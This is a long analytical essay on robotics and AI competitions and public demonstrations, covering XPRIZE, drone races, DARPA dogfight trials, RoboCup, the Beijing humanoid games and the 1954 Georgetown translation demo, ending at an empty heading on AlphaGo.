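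Teams knew the tasks and had sample objects five months ahead, and some built equipment for specific tasks. The last task was to find a rough rock behind a curtain by touch. Team Northeastern put a microphone near the robot's hand so that the operator could hear the scratching. The solution was ingenious, but it did not improve touch sensing. Hauser and colleagues also note that flat ground pushed almost every team towards similar wheeled robots, as we would expect from Letina and Schmutzler's model of teams crowding together.

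The statistics show why contest results are a poor guide to which technologies help. Teams that gave operators force feedback in the arm completed about three more tasks than the others. But their operators also gave higher ratings for sound and vision, which force feedback cannot improve. The better-prepared teams were probably better equipped in every way, including force feedback.

XPRIZE's scoring rule also discouraged a basic safety measure. Every robot needed a wireless emergency stop, but using it ended the run, and judges saw some teams hesitate to press it. Several robots were damaged too badly to run again. DARPA's 2005 race had also required an emergency stop, but neither rewarded nor punished its use.

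Hauser and colleagues report that teams raised over $50 million during the contest, five times the purse. They do not say how much investors would have provided anyway. The contest led to workshops and a professional network, and Hugging Face, an American AI company, bought Pollen Robotics in 2025. The contest did not create a visible industry in robot stand-ins. Video calls already meet most of the needs of a business meeting, and buyers would need a reason to pay much more for a machine that adds a pair of hands.

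### Racing drones

Small drones were much cheaper for researchers to crash. In 2019 the defence company Lockheed Martin sponsored AlphaPilot, a race for autonomous drones. A team from Delft University of Technology won the $1 million prize, but a human pilot was faster on the same course. In 2022 a University of Zurich drone called Swift beat three human champions, winning 15 of its 25 races. The races took place in the researchers' own hall, on a track they had trained Swift to fly.

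In April 2025, fourteen teams flew drones with a single forward-facing camera in a race in Abu Dhabi, which a government research body organised with the Drone Champions League. Delft won again, at speeds of up to 95.8 kilometres an hour, and its drone then beat three former champions of the human league. Swift had already beaten champions, but the Abu Dhabi race showed that a drone could also do so using someone else's track and equipment.

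Race organisers can try to reward safety as well as speed. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues did this in a small 2022 contest, described in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023). Teams wrote software to fly a palm-sized drone through gates, using inaccurate information about the drone's weight and the gates' positions. A run was successful only if the drone hit nothing and broke no limits, and successful runs were ranked by time. A separate ranking rewarded software that needed little flying and computing time to learn. At each of five levels, the top three teams in each ranking received 20, 10 and 5 points.

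The points of the three leading teams show how much the formula mattered:

| Team | Safety and speed | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² (Singapore) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Ekumen (Argentina) | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| USTC (China) | 60 | 25 | 85 |

H² won overall although it had the fewest points for safety and speed. Safety was also scored only as a threshold, so a drone that passed well clear of an obstacle earned no more than one that barely missed it. Participants later rated the contest's relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5 and its relevance to safety at 3.4. The difference is small and few people replied, but it is consistent with scoring that used safety to decide whether a run counted and chose the winner on other qualities.

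In January 2026 Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons, announced a drone race called the AI Grand Prix. All teams use the same model of drone, so they compete only on software, for a purse of $500,000 and the chance of a job at Anduril. Google had recruited from the Urban Challenge after DARPA had paid for it, whereas Anduril designed its own contest as a recruitment test from the start. A race shows better than an interview which engineers can make a drone fly fast by camera, and the purse is small compared with the cost of hiring a team.

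### From simulated dogfights to purchase orders

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 took place entirely in simulation. Programs from eight teams flew F-16s against each other in close-range gun fights. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin in the final and then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force pilot. Heron's program received its opponent's exact position from the simulation, which no real aircraft's sensors can provide. The program also made head-on gun attacks at distances that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

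Tests in real aircraft followed in December 2022, when software began to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The software now had to follow the training rules. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. DARPA said they never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, but it did not say which side won.

DARPA had already announced the programme that included these flights in 2019, before the contest, so the contest did not cause them. DARPA staged it partly to attract new companies to the programme, with some success. Heron was much smaller than the established defence companies it beat, and Shield AI, which makes software for military drones, bought it in 2021.

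By 2026 the Pentagon was using contests to decide what to buy. In its Drone Dominance programme, military operators test companies' small attack drones in the field, and the best-rated companies receive orders. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies in the first phase, at $5,000 each, or $150 million in total. In the last phase, 5 companies would supply 150,000 drones at $2,300 each, or $345 million. The orders planned for the first phase were worth more than 40 times the prize money of the humanoid final. In January 2026 the Pentagon also announced a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a group of drones.

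This is close to the arrangement that Che, Iossa and Rey recommend for a sponsor that will use the invention itself, in which the main reward is a follow-on contract. It also makes leverage easier to explain. A company that spends $5 million on its entry may be investing in the chance of a large order, as it would in its ordinary business, so its spending is weak evidence of how much competition motivates companies.

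### Why some contests led to industries

| Contest | Who would buy the result | What another attempt costs | How close the task was to real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid rescue | Fire services and nuclear operators, rarely | Very high | Props in a simplified building |
| Underground search | Mines and industrial plants | High | Real tunnels and caves |
| Warehouse picking | Amazon and its rivals | Moderate | Ordinary goods on shelves |
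| Belt-drive assembly | Factories, if it beats existing methods | Moderate | Real parts, artificial time limits |
| Robot stand-ins | Unclear | High | An imaginary planet |
| Drone racing and attack drones | Armed forces | Low | Racing shares the flying; field trials are close to use |

Whether a capability gets developed further after a competition seems to depend most on whether a buyer is waiting for it. Google was the buyer for the technology in the driverless races, and the Pentagon is the buyer for the drones in its own trials. Fire departments had a use for the humanoids but couldn't fund ten years of improvements. This also explains why technical quality is a poor predictor of further development. NimbRo's avatar robot was far more impressive than a suction cup, but only the suction cup had a customer.

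Cheap parts matter because they let teams fail more often. Boston Dynamics' contract works out at about $1.55 million for each of the seven teams that first received an Atlas, although it also covered design work. IHMC and Atkeson's team skipped most of their rehearsal because the rules banned safety lines and they feared that a fall would wreck the robot. A drone team can replace a broken propeller and fly again within minutes of a crash. The drone contests benefited because phone makers and hobbyists had already driven down the price of cameras, motion sensors and small motors.

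A realistic task helps a buyer judge the value of a result, but it does not guarantee an original solution. The belt-drive task was realistic, and only a conventional factory cell completed it. That result was useful to manufacturers but disappointing for a sponsor who hoped to change how robots assemble things. The humanoid contest, by contrast, set tasks that required new abilities, but the organisers simplified them so much that a fire chief could learn little from a robot's success.

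These explanations are easy to fit after the fact because they come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known. They also make it harder to give the contests credit. Companies have reason to pursue a technology with a waiting buyer and cheap parts even without a contest, as they did with gene sequencing before the Archon prize. The armed forces of several countries wanted small attack drones because of the war in Ukraine, regardless of drone racing. A contest probably changes most where a buyer exists but doubts that the machine can work, as Google's rivals did with driverless cars. Without a buyer, even a well-run contest may produce little besides experienced people.

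### Arguments over open contests in military skills

An open race for drones that fly by camera advances both military and civilian uses. Such a drone can fly fast through a narrow gap without satellite navigation or a radio link, both of which an enemy can jam, so it has much of what an attack drone needs. The same skills would help a drone search a damaged building or deliver a defibrillator, two of the uses Delft's researchers give for their work.

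Supporters can point out that an open contest finds people whom military buyers would otherwise overlook, as the AlphaDogfight Trials did with Heron. It also informs the public. Because DARPA broadcast the trials and explained the conditions, outside pilots could object that the program had perfect knowledge of its opponent and took shots that would be reckless in real flight. If the contest had been secret, officials might have heard only that software had beaten a pilot 5–0. Secrecy also protects very little if rival armies are developing the skill anyway.

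The last argument is weaker than it looks, because armies and armed groups differ in engineering skill. A militia cannot develop camera-guided flight as easily as a rich state can, so it gains most from published code that already works on a cheap drone. Teetaert and colleagues made their tools public so that anyone could enter from anywhere and repeat the results. This is good scientific practice, and the danger was limited because their tiny drones flew in a hall where external cameras tracked them. The same openness would carry more risk in a contest for drones that find and follow a vehicle outdoors.

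Contests can also draw people into weapons work gradually. A student may enter a race for the sport and only later consider what the sponsor sells. Anduril is at least open about its business and the jobs. Google reportedly worried that DARPA's funding of Schaft would tie the company to the military, and Schaft could respond by funding itself. A student who can get a good drone and a large audience only through a weapons company has less freedom to do the same.

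A further objection is that speed and hits are easy to score, while it is hard to stage a fair test of whether a machine recognises a civilian or correctly decides not to attack. Teams will therefore improve what the organisers can measure. The jet tests suggest that the problem lies in the rules rather than in competition itself, since later software had to respect the limits after earlier software had won with forbidden head-on attacks. But DARPA could impose those limits because it ran the later programme and put safety pilots in the aircraft. The organiser of an open race cannot control what entrants do with their software afterwards.

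On balance, there is a stronger case for publishing results than for publishing code. Scores and test conditions help citizens and officials judge a military technology, and give an opponent little it could not guess. Publishing a working system helps other researchers, but also gives the capability to people who could not have built it themselves.

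## Robot leagues and the humanoid games

A league can change its task every year, unlike a one-off prize, which usually keeps the task its sponsor announced. Organisers drop tasks that have become easy and add ones slightly beyond what the best teams can do. Teams that expect to return keep their software and pass it on to new students, so a rule can shape their work long after the tournament that introduced it. RoboCup, the best-known robot league, has worked this way since 1997.

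### Robot football

In 1993 Minoru Asada, Hiroaki Kitano and other Japanese researchers planned a robot soccer contest called the Robot J-League. *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) recounts how requests from abroad turned it into an international project, RoboCup, which held its first tournament in Nagoya in 1997. The founders aimed to beat the human world champions with a team of humanoid robots by 2050. The chess computer Deep Blue also defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), the founders wanted a challenge that needed a body as well as a brain.

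Teams cannot decide what to build next from a goal 53 years away, so they work from the yearly rules. In 2015 the humanoid league replaced its green carpet with artificial grass, where the painted lines varied in appearance and were no longer clearly white. *RoboCup 2016 Humanoid TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) describes how the University of Bonn's team changed its vision software in response. In 2017 the league allowed three robots a side and added games in which robots from different universities had to play together. *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) reports that the Bonn team also upgraded an old robot to get up after a fall, because the rules required it. The rule clearly caused that upgrade, but it did not advance the field, because other humanoids could already stand up by themselves.

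In RoboCup's Standard Platform League, every team had to use the same robot. The league first used Sony's robot dog Aibo and, from 2008, NAO, a 58-centimetre humanoid from the French company Aldebaran. Only the code differed, as The Conversation explained in 2014. Students who might otherwise have repaired gearboxes worked on vision, positioning and passing. The rule also made the league dependent on one supplier at a time. Sony stopped making the dog in 2006, and Aldebaran went bankrupt in 2025.

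### The 2026 tournament

In July 2025, RoboCup's president announced in *Re-Imagining RoboCup* (Visser, 2025) that the Standard Platform League would merge with the league for small humanoids. He also said that 2027 would be the last international tournament for wheeled football robots and simulated football, although regional events could continue. The federation then made agreements with two Chinese manufacturers, Booster and Unitree. RoboCup (2026) said that Booster would lend out a pool of 20 robots, so that a team that brought two could play with up to five.

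The division that the University of Texas at Austin entered grew from 4 teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Irving (2026), in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, attributes this growth to the merger and to Booster's T1 robot. Much of it probably came from existing robot football teams that the merger brought together. Liu and Wei (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that 38 teams across the tournament used Booster robots, up from 5 the year before, and that these robots won every title for two-legged humanoids. However, RoboCup does not seem to have spread to more countries. Chen (2026), in China Science Daily, reports 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, and The Conversation reported 45 countries for 2013.

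Booster, which sells ready-made robots, says they free teams to concentrate on vision, decisions and teamwork, according to Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*, an article in the state-run Global Times. This claim fits only some of the teams. B-Human, a team from Bremen that won every football tournament it entered in 2026, was already using a ready-made robot, NAO, and had done so for years. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team kept most of its software for estimating positions but had to develop new software for detecting the ball and other robots, and for walking, kicking and getting up. Switching to a new robot therefore gave B-Human more work on movement. The Austin team borrowed its third robot from a shared pool and spent much of the first two days adapting to different cameras and firmware.

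After the official competition, B-Human beat another German team, HTWK Robots, 4–0 in the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoids. The robots were much smaller than human players, and the match lasted only one half, according to DFKI, the German research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen.

B-Human could play eleven a side partly because of work from other RoboCup leagues. To assign ten players to ten positions, its old software compared all 3,628,800 possible arrangements. That took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, but the robots need a new assignment 60 times a second. The team switched to a roughly 7,000 times faster method that researchers had developed for simulated football. Simulated teams had played eleven a side for decades, since an extra software player costs almost nothing. In 2026, according to RoboCup, the 3D simulation league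 also planned to adopt a simulator with Booster's T1 robot, which should make such transfers easier. RoboCup is ending simulated football at its international tournament, however, and so is giving up a cheap place to develop tactics.

A league's rules can also influence robot design after the league is gone. The Standard Platform League allowed each team about a tenth of the 12,000 wireless messages per match that the merged league allows, so B-Human designed its robots to make most decisions individually. It kept that design when the limit rose.

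### Homes, disaster sites and warehouses

Most claims about RoboCup's influence on research come from its participants. *Simulation leagues* (2014) calls the 2050 goal a major driver of AI research, and cites more than 23,000 results for the word "RoboCup" in a literature database. That total presumably includes papers that only mention the league. Better evidence comes from RoboCup@Home, in which robots do household tasks in a mock apartment.

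Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2019), in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, drew on their own experience as competitors and referees and on teams' descriptions of their robots. In 2017 and 2018, every team used at least part of ROS, a free toolkit of robot software. GMapping, a free program, accounted for 69 per cent of the mapping methods that teams reported, and YOLO, a neural network, was the most common way to recognise objects. All three came from outside the league. *RoboCup@Home 2024 OPL Winner NimbRo* (Memmesheimer, Nogga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Bonn team that won in 2024 also relied on outside advances, using large language models to understand commands and plan tasks. Matamoros and colleagues believe that the contest sometimes directs research on household robots. Their survey suggests a smaller effect: the league gives teams a reason to combine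 other people's tools and find out where the combination fails.

The league's scores are a poor measure of progress because the organisers keep changing the tests. After the leading teams' scores fell for several years, the organisers redesigned the scoring in 2014 to measure individual abilities over repeated attempts. Scores rose in 2016. In 2017, when the tasks became harder and some experienced teams moved to new branches, scores fell to one of the lowest levels in the league's history.

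Teams also avoided tasks they found difficult. In 2017 every team in the branch without hardware restrictions skipped opening a cupboard door, and most skipped it again in 2018. In the new branches, the organisers' choice of robot had an even stronger effect. One branch used Toyota's HSR, which opens doors with ease, and another used SoftBank's Pepper, which is so limited physically that teams avoided handling objects. By choosing Pepper, the organisers steered those teams away from research on handling objects, though no rule forbade it. Potential customers polled by Matamoros and colleagues asked for robots that could clean toilets, iron clothes and wash the dog, but the contest mostly involved picking up small, regular objects that weighed less than a kilogram.

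RoboCup's rescue league has helped to produce a set of standard robot tests that people outside the league use. In 2026, 23 teams sent robots through ten lanes with obstacles such as gravel, ramps, pipes, doors, stairs and a maze. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, explain that many of the lanes come from test methods developed by a committee of ASTM International, an American standards body. The committee's chair works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contest also improves the tests. NIST says that their development "relies heavily on robot competitions", and ASTM International describes finalists repeating the same task ten times, which produces data that a single laboratory would not have the resources to collect.

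A buyer who sees a robot succeed once at a contest learns very little about its reliability, and repeated runs show much more. A robot that works half the time has an even chance of passing one run but only about one chance in a thousand of passing ten in a row. Even a robot that works 90 per cent of the time has about a two in three chance of failing at least one of ten runs. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* lets fire and police departments use the standard tests instead of contest results. The US Army's research laboratory and the Pentagon's organisation for countering roadside bombs also supported the work, so the tests help armies choose robots too.

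Unitree's A2-W, a commercial robot with wheels on its four legs, won the 2026 rescue contest. RoboCup is now preparing a branch in which every team will use this model and must publish its software after each world championship. Wang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, expect this to attract AI researchers who cannot build robots. The branch would depend on one manufacturer, as the football league once depended on Sony and Aldebaran.

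The most famous company with roots in RoboCup is Kiva Systems, the warehouse-robot firm that Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million. Its co-founder Raffaello D'Andrea had led Cornell University's team to several RoboCup titles with small wheeled robots, and Kiva also needed to coordinate many wheeled robots in a shared space. But the idea of bringing shelves to workers came from Mick Mountz, who had seen how expensive it was to fill orders at the failed online grocer Webvan. RoboCup probably gave Kiva an engineer with rare experience. Without the league, Mountz might have found someone else or taken longer to make the robots work.

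### School leagues

School leagues could steer robotics by changing what young people study. In contests run by FIRST, an American charity founded by the inventor Dean Kamen in 1989, teenagers build robots for a new game each year. In a 2005 evaluation, Brandeis University researchers found that former participants were roughly three times as likely to have majored in engineering as students of similar background in a national survey.

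Some of that gap must come from self-selection. Suppose 30 of every 100 students who join a robotics team would have studied engineering anyway, compared with 10 of every 100 similar students who do not join. If 40 of the team members go on to study engineering, a simple comparison makes it look as if the league added 30 engineering students, when it added 10.

In 2012 Brandeis began a stronger study, commissioned by FIRST. It followed more than 1,200 students, about two-thirds of them FIRST participants and the rest from maths and science classes in the same schools. The researchers asked about students' interests at the start, so they could compare changes and adjust for earlier differences. Participants were about twice as likely as the other students to become more interested in science and engineering, and the gains were larger for girls. This is reasonable evidence that the league has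 some effect, but the questionnaire may have missed some earlier differences, such as whether a student already spent weekends building machines. Assigning places on oversubscribed teams by lottery would solve this problem, but nobody seems to have done so for a long-term study. Even then, a rise in engineering students would not show how many ended up in robotics.

### Beijing's half-marathons and Games

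In April 2025 a development zone in Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Six of the 21 robots finished. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, while the fastest man took just over an hour. Tiangong Ultra's maker, X-Humanoid, is partly state-owned, so public money supported both the race and its winner. A year later, robots outperformed the human runners, according to a city official quoted in the state-run China Daily's *World Humanoid Robot Games draws 2,056 entries to Beijing* (2026).

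The city also held the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025. The second, a year later, was much larger, but state media disagreed about the growth. Xinhua reported in *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) that the number of teams quadrupled. Global Times correctly reported in *Robot participation quadruples at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) that the number of robots, rather than teams, quadrupled, while China Daily quoted an official who said the number of robots had doubled. Zhang, Tao and Sun give the 400-metre times for large robots in *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Global Times, 2026).

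| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 280 | 666 | 2.4 times as many |
| Robots | Over 500 | 2,056 | About 4 times as many |
| Events | 26 | 51 | Almost twice as many |
| Matches | 487 | 1,301 | 2.7 times as many |
| 400-metre record | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 times as fast |

Chinese teams made up 641 of the 666 in 2026, including 49 from a single Beijing university. A university can form that many teams from its existing students, so the number of entries does not measure how many people were new to robotics.

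### Workplace tasks, orders and standards

The 2026 Games included 21 contests based on workplaces and other practical settings. In a mock hotel, robots had half an hour to move luggage, restock rooms and make beds. In a makeshift restaurant, they heated snacks and lost points if they set the microwave timer wrong by more than a minute. A separate contest for robot hands included weighing powder and picking up beans with tweezers. City officials said they designed the workplace events after consulting employers in retail, hospitality, manufacturing and other sectors, according to China Daily's *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption* (2026).

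In the workplace contests, an autonomous robot kept its full score and a remote-controlled one kept half. A team whose human operator can complete 90 per cent of the tasks therefore scores higher with autonomy once its software can complete more than 45 per cent. The rule encourages teams to rely on software even when a human operator would do the job better. That gives them practice with autonomy, but buyers in the audience will see more failures.

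Beijing invited factories, hotels, universities and tourism companies to the Games and set aside space for them to meet robot makers, because it wants them to place orders. The plan resembles the Pentagon's drone trials, except that the Pentagon planned to buy from the best companies itself. Some robot makers were already finding customers before the new workplace contests took place, so the contests cannot have caused those sales. Robotera, a Beijing start-up, said in June 2026 that its robots worked in Chinese logistics centres and had reached about 85 per cent of human efficiency in some of them.

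Liu Weiliang, an official at the city's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that performance at the Games "provides evidence of commercial viability". In the same article, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing said that robots can succeed almost every time in controlled settings, but that performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. This is a reason to doubt Liu's claim, because real hotel rooms and guests vary more than a contest set.

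Liu's superior, Jiang Guangzhi, expects many contest rules to become technical standards. A contest can supply a useful first draft, but more work has to follow. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, describe benchmarks as informal standards, while a formal standard needs expert drafting, review and approval by a recognised body. Even then it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. The tests used in RoboCup Rescue have been through such a process, and they define how to measure a robot but let buyers decide how good it must be. To become a standard, a Beijing rule against spilling drinks would need an exact limit, a set-up that others can copy and many repeated runs. Since 96 per cent of the teams were Chinese, standards based on the Games might also favour designs that Chinese companies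 already sell.

### Accidents and safety rules

In the 2025 half-marathon, one robot hit a railing and caused its operator to fall. At the Games that August, a Unitree robot in the 1,500 metres ran into a man beside the track and knocked him down. Faster robots could do more damage. *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily, reports that Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in 2026. That is almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record, and an average speed of 11.6 metres per second. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so at that average the robot had more than 130 times the energy it would have at a walking pace of one metre per second.

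Judges in the hotel contest considered collisions, completed tasks and smoothness. If a collision only lowers the score, a team can offset it by making more beds. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, argue that safety should be a mandatory category. They spent three years evaluating robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a library, and found that industrial safety tests assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. That is also a poor assumption for a hotel with children and elderly guests.

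### Publicity or better robots

The sporting events attract the most scepticism. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Reuters in 2025 that feats such as running and dancing were interesting but showed little about useful work or basic intelligence. China Daily acknowledged that people online were debating whether the government was wasting money on the marathon and the Games. In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. Theories of crowding predict such duplication when a subject is fashionable and subsidised, and a televised boxing match could make it worse by drawing more companies into making the same kind of robot.

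Jiang, speaking for the organisers, says that events such as the long jump and weightlifting push engineers to improve joint motors and reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force. This is plausible, since a sprinting robot needs light, powerful motors, and better balance would help a robot recover from a push at work. The much faster 400-metre time shows that the machines improved, but manufacturers were already competing to build better ones. To credit the Games, the organisers would need to show that parts or methods developed for the races were later used in robots that do practical work.

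Shao Yuanxin, whose company RobStride makes joint motors, defended the events in China Daily, saying they could help the industry collect data, train people and create jobs. He added that his company had exported more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Shao benefits when more people build robots, and his export figures could just reflect growing demand abroad. Thompson (2026), in *Humanoid 'Olympics' reveal why the US can't compete with China's robots*, credits China's advanced technology industry for its lead. This explanation is more convincing than the Games, because Chinese factories were already making motors, batteries and sensors in large numbers for cars and electronics.

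The races may still have changed what some engineers worked on. A team with one year to prepare for a sprint has less time to improve its robot's hands, which matter more in most jobs. The organisers responded to part of this criticism by adding the workplace and hand contests, although Thompson reports that sprinters and boxers still attracted most of the interest in 2026.

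## Public demonstrations and their effect on money and policy

The robots that raced in Beijing were timed and had opponents, but when a company films its own robot, viewers see only what the company chose to show, and nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Such demonstrations have still helped to raise money for decades, and some writers credit one of them with changing China's national policy.

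### How a demonstration persuades

In the 1660s Robert Boyle demonstrated air-pump experiments to members of the Royal Society in London. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer argue in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) that he needed respectable witnesses because their agreement persuaded others to accept the results as fact. Boyle also wrote long reports, which included his failures, so that readers could feel they had been present. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the Society chose whom to admit, so its witnesses were not really the public.

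The sociologist Claude Rosental studies modern demonstrations, from product videos to military parades. According to the ASA Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021), he treats them as "fundamental forms of interaction and exchange" as well as ways to prove, persuade and promote. For instance, a laboratory that shows a funder a half-built robot also learns what the funder would pay for.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at the research laboratory Xerox PARC, examines what pictures leave out. In notes on one of her talks, Lloyd describes a photograph of a computer screen and an engineer's pointing hand, with almost everything around them cropped out. The missing part often includes the work that makes a machine behave. In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman recalls visiting Kismet, an MIT robot with a movable face. On video, Kismet had responded vividly to its designer,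 but Suchman and her fellow visitors could not get the same responses.

Funders usually pay for what they expect a demonstrated machine to become, so its makers have a reason to encourage optimistic forecasts even when they describe the present machine accurately.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Linguists at Georgetown University had prepared the system with IBM. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins uses the surviving dictionary entries to reconstruct how the system worked.

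Each entry carried number codes, and a rule used the codes of nearby entries to choose between two English words or to change the word order. The verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, could become "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the code of the entry just before it. The code for "Vladimir" led to "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and the code for "compounds" led to "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". The subject of the second sentence is "science", so the program chose the right verb by checking the wrong word, which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery". The rule would have mistranslated a sentence in which the verb came just after "Vladimir" but meant "constitutes".

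The linguists also avoided difficult Russian. Their sentences had no negatives or questions, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, so a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more sentences of the same type. The sentences on general topics depended on codes written specially for them, and newspapers preferred to quote these.

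IBM disclosed the size of the experiment, and reporters repeated the figures of 250 words and six rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. He also predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The experiment had one rule for every 42 dictionary items, while his forecast allowed one for every 200, even though a larger vocabulary brings more ambiguous words. Reporters knew that the vocabulary was small but apparently did not know that the linguists had fitted the codes to the sentences. Their readers could easily conclude that most of the remaining work was adding words.

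The CIA soon began to fund research at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation, providing about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim was probably to attract such funds. Dostert was also a friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, so the demonstration may mostly have given Dulles a public reason to back someone he already trusted. The new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

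The event's effect on the rest of the field is less clear. Hutchins says it stimulated research elsewhere, but he also reports that three of the institutions he names, MIT, the University of Washington and Birkbeck College in London, had people working on the subject before 1954. A Defense Department official had already said at a 1952 conference that government money would probably be available. Gordin, in *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, ties the early work to the political pressures of the Cold War, which would have existed without the demonstration.

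The American demonstration also impressed the Soviets. Dimitrij Panov, who directed a Soviet scientific institute, apparently saw a demonstration at IBM in early 1954, and Soviet researchers began work on their own system late that year. The timing was favourable because the Soviet government had lifted its restrictions on this area of computing after Stalin's death in 1953.

### The bill in 1966

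In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. ALPAC (1966) estimated that the government had spent about $20 million over ten years and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The Air Force's machine-aided translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract human translators.

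*The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, prints recent output from four systems, followed by sentences from the 1954 experiment, and describes the older sentences as more readable. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison was unfair because the later systems had to translate an ordinary article on space biology, while the 1954 program translated only sentences prepared for it. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes this as perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. He also estimates that American research on machine translation had received about $12–13 million. Dostert's 1954 demonstration had helped to raise money, but twelve years later critics used it as a standard that no general system could meet.

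Most American government support disappeared for about twenty years after the report, but the decline had already begun. Georgetown received none after 1963, and projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964. The committee also found little need for machine translation, since the government had no vacancies for translators and more than 500 translators had registered for work in the Washington area. A more candid demonstration in 1954 might have prevented some disappointment, but it could not have created demand for machine translation.

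### Chess and the attraction of visible progress

Unlike machine translation, chess gave AI researchers a way to show the public that their programs were improving. The researchers compared the game to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues that chess drew AI towards one technique, deep search, and away from more general questions.

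The technique, called minimax, works backwards from possible future positions. Suppose a formula scores positions so that higher numbers favour White, and the program, playing White, is considering two moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +3 or −1; after the second, +1 or 0. Black will pick whatever is worst for White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second 0, and the program plays the second. Minimax needs little knowledge of chess beyond the scoring formula, but it needs speed. With about 38 legal moves in each position, looking ahead by two moves for each side means examining about 2 million positions.

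Claude Shannon, the mathematician who described the minimax approach to computer chess in 1950, preferred programs that examined only a few promising moves, as people do. But minimax programs played better on faster computers without any new ideas, and tournaments and ratings made the improvement easy to see. Ensmenger reports that programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives after a minimax program won American computer championships in the early 1970s. From 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for a program that could beat the world champion, whatever method it used. In 1997 John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, complained that computer chess researchers had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing and end up mainly with very fast flies.

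Ensmenger's evidence is strong on computer chess and weaker on the rest of AI. He shows that minimax search displaced other approaches to chess, but he does not count the people or grants that chess took from research on language or vision. Much of the later work came from hobbyists with home computers, who probably would not have studied those subjects anyway. Funding for AI fell in the 1970s after a critical British report, and steady progress in chess may have protected the field's reputation. Chess ratings also put people and machines on the same scale, which is why Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, carried a proposal to use chess to measure how far AI still had to go. Search proved useful beyond chess when AlphaGo combined it with neural networks to master the board game Go.

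IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, using 480 specialised chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An estimate often attributed to IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million. That estimate measures attention, and there seem to be no public figures for how many extra computers IBM sold because of the match. IBM's shares rose that month, but so did the American stock market. The company dismantled the machine after the match. Its designers published a technical paper in 2002, but Ensmenger says IBM never explained to researchers' satisfaction how the machine worked.

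The match had a clearer effect on IBM's plans. The company looked for another public contest and built Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then spent billions of dollars on a health business under the Watson name, although winning a quiz was poor evidence that a machine could advise on cancer. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using the system to treat patients. IBM sold much of the health business in 2022.

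### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

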